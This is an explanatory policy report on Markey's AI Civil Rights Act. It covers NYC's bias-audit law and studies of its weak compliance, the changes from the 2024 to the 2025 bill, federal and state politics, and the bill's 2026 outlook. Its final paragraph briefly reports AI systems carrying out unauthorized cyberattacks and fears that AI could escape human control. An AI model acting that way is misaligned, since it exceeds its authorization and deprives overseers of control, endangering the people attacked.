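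Workday opposed private lawsuits in California. Fortune (2024) reported that the company endorsed an AI bill there after legislators removed individuals' right to sue. Workday argued that judges, many of whom are not technical experts, would apply the law inconsistently. As the defendant in Mobley's case, it has an interest in the question, but the risk is real when the law leaves terms such as "harm" unclear. FTC rules could reduce that risk. The size of the awards is harder to defend, since a company facing an $8.7 million class action might settle even a weak claim.

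The California Chamber of Commerce feared that litigation would make companies' impact assessments public. Under Markey's bill, much of the content of such assessments would become public without a lawsuit. Companies could withhold trade secrets, but an embarrassing result would not necessarily qualify as one.

The remaining objection is that the bill is too broad. It covers software that only helps a human decide, so it might apply to a program that summarizes interview notes. NetChoice argued that "reasonably foreseeable" in the Connecticut bill was unconstitutionally vague, and it could say the same of "plausible" harm in Markey's bill. Supporters can reply that a narrow definition makes the law easier to evade, and there is some evidence for this from New York City.

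### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them audited independently every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and the combination of the two, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, so under this law an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

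The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices in late 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

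The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided their tools fall outside the definition. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so the exact rates may not hold for the whole city.

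Nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Hiding a bad result can make financial sense because the city's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could help plaintiffs in a much larger discrimination case.

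A later and larger collection of audits looks less favorable. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to fall below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53 percent. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which endorses Markey's bill.

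Missing data made even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55 percent of White applicants, the ratio is 0.91. But if another 50 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the tool might have selected anywhere from 50 to 100 of 150 Black applicants, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. Using this deliberately extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones demographically, the figure fell to 28 percent.

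Some audits did not measure real decisions. The city allows test data when there is too little real data, and in at least one case the scores came from a random-number function. Such an audit can't show how the tool treats actual applicants.

The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide biases that run in opposite directions. If the tool selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for one job, then 60 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 White applicants for another, each job has a ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.0.

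Bommasani and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Overall, its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. Among 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 percent had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Most applicants had not reported their race, and many lived outside the United States, so the result is not an estimate for American employers in general. But it shows that a vendor can pass a pooled audit even when the ratio is below 0.8 for some of its customers' positions.

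The study also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than chance would predict. An audit of one employer would miss this, and Markey's bill would not require vendors to look for it.

Enforcement in New York has been weak too. The law relies on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and gives job seekers no right to sue. The State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found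 at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

Markey's bill would avoid several of New York's weaknesses, but others would remain.

| Problem in New York | The 2024 bill |
|---|---|
| Only employers and employment agencies have duties, though vendors build most of the tools | Vendors have duties too, and must help their customers comply |
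| No agency publishes the audits in one place | The FTC would run a searchable public repository |
| Audits cover only race and sex | Audits would cover all the bill's protected characteristics |
| Employers can keep using a tool with poor results | Companies must take reasonable steps to reduce harm, and the ban on disparate impact applies |
| Employers judge whether the law applies to them | The definition is broader, but companies judge whether they need an auditor |
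| Applicants' race or sex is often unknown | Companies still need not collect it |
| Pooled data can hide gaps in particular jobs | Each deployer checks its own use, but need not check each job separately |

The bill handles company discretion somewhat better than New York's rules do. A New York employer that decides it is exempt leaves no public record of that decision. Markey's bill would give the FTC a written finding to check, but a company that decides its software is not a covered algorithm would still file nothing.

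The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, concluded that Local Law 144 had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. That verdict is fair, but no one has measured whether discrimination rose or fell, partly because nobody knows which employers use the tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees. New York's experience is good evidence that employers will publish few audits when they can decide that the law does not apply to them and seldom face a penalty. It is weaker evidence about audits under a law with a ban on biased results, large penalties and private lawsuits, because New York's audit law has none of these.

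## The 2025 version and the bill's fate

Congress referred the 2024 bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Markey introduced it and took no further action. The bill lapsed without a vote on 3 January 2025 because unfinished bills do not carry over from one two-year Congress to the next.

Markey reintroduced the bill as S. 3308 on 2 December 2025. Four Democratic senators co-sponsored it, Cory Booker of New Jersey, Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii. The Senate sent it to the same committee as before. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, introduced the identical H.R. 6356 that day with 21 co-sponsors, also all Democrats. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the latter probably because one section would create a job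 category for algorithm auditors in the federal civil service.

At the press conference, Markey answered the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Government Executive quoted him as calling for "not just technological leadership, but moral leadership as well". Republicans controlled both chambers, so they decided which bills got a hearing.

### What changed in the text

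The House print of the 2025 bill repeats long stretches of the 2024 bill word for word and keeps the same two-stage audit. Many of the changes tidy up the drafting, but several change whom the bill would apply to.

The 2025 bill narrows part of the definition of a covered algorithm. The 2024 bill covered software that helps create any "product or information" connected with a consequential action, but the 2025 bill requires the product or information to be an "integral part" of that action. A rental-market report that leasing staff glance at before choosing a tenant would probably no longer count under this clause. But both versions separately cover anything that "facilitates human decision making", and the new limit does not apply there, so a program that summarizes interview notes might still be covered. An employer could reply that this reading gives the words "integral part" almost no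 effect. The FTC would have less power to resolve the question in the employer's favor, because the 2025 bill lets it only add kinds of software to the definition, while the 2024 bill let it expand or narrow the definition.

The 2025 bill is clearer about how it applies to government. It now defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm for a "commercial act", meaning one done for money or something else of value. Police departments and courts don't normally act in exchange for either, so a deployer's duties probably wouldn't apply to most of their uses. Their suppliers would be covered, because the definition of a developer now expressly includes anyone who builds an algorithm for a government entity. A company selling a bail risk score, for example, would have to evaluate it before the sale. But the yearly check is a deployer's duty, so unless a paid contractor ran the software, there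 might be no one required to check whether the score had harmed defendants.

The 2025 version added school discipline, mortgage lending, insurance claims, medical treatment options and the maintenance of voter rolls to the list of consequential actions. It removed advocacy for political candidates, which had been an obvious target for a free-speech challenge. It also replaced the general entry for legal services with one on findings of guilt or liability, including arbitration.

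The 2025 version added marital status and immigration status to the protected characteristics. Federal lending law already protects marital status, but the Fair Housing Act does not, so the bill would make it easier to challenge a tenant-screening score that favored married couples. Immigration status is more contentious because federal credit rules let lenders consider it, and employers must refuse to hire people who are not authorized to work. The bill preserves duties under other federal laws, which should protect employers. Lenders would have a weaker defense because federal rules allow them to consider immigration status but don't require it.

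The ban now applies to a disparate impact "in a manner that prevents" equal enjoyment of a good or service, while the 2024 bill referred to a disparate impact "in" equal enjoyment. A landlord who charged one group larger deposits might argue that nobody was prevented from renting. The tenants would answer that paying more for the same apartment is not equal enjoyment, and their argument is probably stronger.

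A smaller edit to the exception for pricing and service could cause more trouble. Both versions allow a company to deny service or charge a different price if the difference is "necessary and directly related to the value" that the algorithm provides to the company. In 2024 the exception began "Nothing in this subsection", which limited it to the ban on retaliation, but the 2025 version begins "Nothing in this Act". Read literally, the new wording would let the landlord use the exception as a defense to a claim of disparate impact, without having to show that no fairer alternative existed. A court might reject that reading, since the sentence is still in the section on retaliation and would otherwise undercut the bill's main prohibition. The sponsors could remove the risk by restoring the word "subsection".

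The bill also adds an exemption from the ban for good-faith security research and for other research that is not part of a commercial act. University researchers could study a biased model without breaking the ban, but a company testing a product it meant to sell would have to rely on the older exception for self-testing.

### Changes to the audits

The definition of an independent auditor no longer disqualifies a person for having a contract to do the audit, but it excludes anyone with a "reasonably foreseeable future financial interest" in the company. This would exclude an auditor who had already agreed to advise the company the following year. It is less clear whether it would exclude one who only hoped for such work.

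The 2025 bill loosens the standard for testing. The 2024 version required the vendor's auditor to report whether there was "sufficient testing" across demographic groups, and the 2025 version changes this to "reasonable testing, if any". Suppose the vendor's data include only 40 applicants with limited English, and the score approves 50 percent of them and 60 percent of a much larger comparison group. Chance could easily produce that gap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points, the vendor would need about 200 such applicants. An auditor could call the test on 40 people reasonable, given the data available, but could hardly call it sufficient. The new wording is more realistic for small vendors, but gives them less reason to collect better data.

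Several other changes affect how the audits would work in practice.

| Subject | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records | Keep for 5 years | Keep for 10 years | Investigators could trace a problem further back |
| FTC rules on the short checks | Due in 18 months | Due in 2 years | Companies could spend longer checking without instructions |
| Vendor's full evaluation | No separate account of training | Must describe the training process and data | Auditors would give readers more to examine |
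| Public repository | FTC may remove trade secrets | FTC may also withhold whatever public-records law allows | Other confidential business information could stay secret |
| Human alternatives | FTC weighs "technical and economic feasibility" | FTC weighs "feasibility" | Cost matters less explicitly |
| Retaliation | Protects people who use their rights or report violations | Also protects people who raise concerns or help investigators | Insiders could speak up earlier |

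The change to the repository matters most for the public. A poor test result is rarely a trade secret, but a company might persuade the FTC that the result is confidential commercial information.

The 2025 bill would also give the FTC and other federal agencies 180 days to agree in writing on how to share information, refer complaints and divide enforcement. A biased hiring tool could concern both the FTC and the EEOC, and without an agreement each might leave the case to the other. The 2025 bill drops an earlier plan for the US Digital Service, a White House technology office, to hire algorithm auditors. President Trump had turned that office into the US DOGE Service in January 2025, as the base for his cost-cutting program.

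### The federal retreat from disparate impact

When Markey wrote the 2024 bill, the agencies that would help enforce it shared much of its purpose. In the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice, the FTC, the EEOC and other agencies took the position that existing law already applied to automated systems, and that skewed data or poor design could lead these systems to discriminate unlawfully.

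Trump reversed this policy on 23 April 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible federal policy and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directed several officials, including the FTC's chair, to review pending cases that relied on the theory. Its reasoning was much the same as that of the Office of Legal Counsel's later objection to the EEOC's guidelines.

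Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but they can expect less help from the government. The EEOC told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive its funding.

Markey's bill would put a new form of the doctrine into statute, where an executive order could not remove it. That makes the bill more valuable to its supporters than it was in 2024, but it also makes the president less likely to sign it.

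### A different FTC

The bill relies heavily on the FTC. By law, no more than three of the agency's five commissioners may belong to one party. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, so only Republicans remained when Markey reintroduced the bill.

The FTC had previously brought cases about algorithmic bias. In December 2023 it barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for security for five years, after alleging that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. The Rytr case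 did not involve discrimination, but the reversal suggests that the agency had become more reluctant to hold AI companies responsible for what users could do with their tools.

Such an agency could weaken the bill by writing undemanding rules for the short checks, accepting every finding of no harm, and limiting human appeals to a few kinds of decision. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still enforce the ban without the FTC's consent. But they might not see companies' filings with the agency, and a landlord who followed weak federal rules would have a good defense against a claim about the audit duties.

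### The dispute over state laws

Markey's bill would set a federal minimum and let states require more, as the federal minimum wage law does. Congress could instead have the law override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Section 405 of both versions preserves duties under state and local law, and the 2025 bill adds that rules made under it may not weaken stricter requirements from a federal or state agency. New York City could still require an audit of every covered hiring tool, even where an employer found no plausible harm under the federal law.

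The bill does not suit companies that want one national rulebook, because they would have to meet a demanding national standard and keep track of state rules as well. Civil rights groups see the states as a safeguard when federal agencies lose interest. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee on why state law is critical to protecting civil rights from technology companies.

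Republican leaders tried for much of 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of its budget bill, without adding federal rules on discrimination. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The vote overstates opposition to the idea, because several senators who voted to remove the moratorium, including Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, had supported some version of it days earlier. When the AI Civil Rights Act returned in December, Republicans were considering another moratorium in the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. MeriTalk reported that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI-related laws that year.

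On 11 December 2025, nine days after the reintroduction, Trump issued an order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for legislation to override state rules. The order could not invalidate a state law by itself, since that takes a statute or a court ruling. Brown (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that by August 2026 civil rights advocates were warning that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI.

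The order singled out Colorado, whose 2024 law was the closest any state had come to Markey's bill. That law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments. Unlike Markey's bill, it left enforcement to the state attorney general and exempted many small deployers from the assessments.

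According to the order, Colorado's ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This is a real concern if a company changes accurate predictions until the groups' results are equal. The concern is weaker when the problem is what the model was built to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues stopped using cost as a proxy for illness in the health-care score they studied, the score became fairer and more accurate about illness.

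Colorado's legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of adverse decisions. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the compulsory impact assessments. Markey's bill would impose stricter versions of both. Colorado's retreat is a bad sign for the bill, because Democrats controlled the state's legislature and governorship throughout.

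### The bill in 2026

By 3 September 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives version of the bill had 30 sponsors, all Democrats, eight more than at the start. The Senate bill's record, checked on 2 September, still listed the original five sponsors. Neither bill's record showed a hearing, a vote or any other action after the referrals of 2 December 2025.

Markey made the bill part of a larger program. On 10 July 2026 he announced an "AI accountability agenda" of close to a dozen bills, according to Stan (2026) in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*. Biased algorithms were among its targets, but the centerpiece was a plan to require federal certification of data centers before construction. Congress made little progress on binding AI rules that autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked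 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The elections of 3 November changed the bill's outlook. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Markey, who had faced a primary challenge from Representative Seth Moulton, beat the Republican John Deaton (WAMC, 2026, *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid*). He took 63 percent of the vote and will serve another six years (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*).

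In a speech in Washington on 1 December, Markey called the elections a referendum on AI and the data centers that power it. Saxena (2026) reported in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part* that Markey wants federal protections in six areas: civil rights, children, workers, health care, data centers and sharing the wealth that AI creates.

The AI Civil Rights Act will lapse again when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first. To revive it, Markey and Clarke would have to introduce it a third time and collect their co-sponsors again. Democratic committee chairs could give it its first hearing, and a Democratic majority could pass it in the House without Republican votes.

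Passing the bill would be harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so 54 Democrats would need six Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, including about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. No Republican has sponsored either version.

The bill would also have to compete with other AI concerns for Democrats' attention. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) opens its account of the party's plans with AI systems that have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and the fear that future ones could escape human control. Biased tenant-screening scores are a more ordinary problem, and Congress could easily postpone dealing with them.
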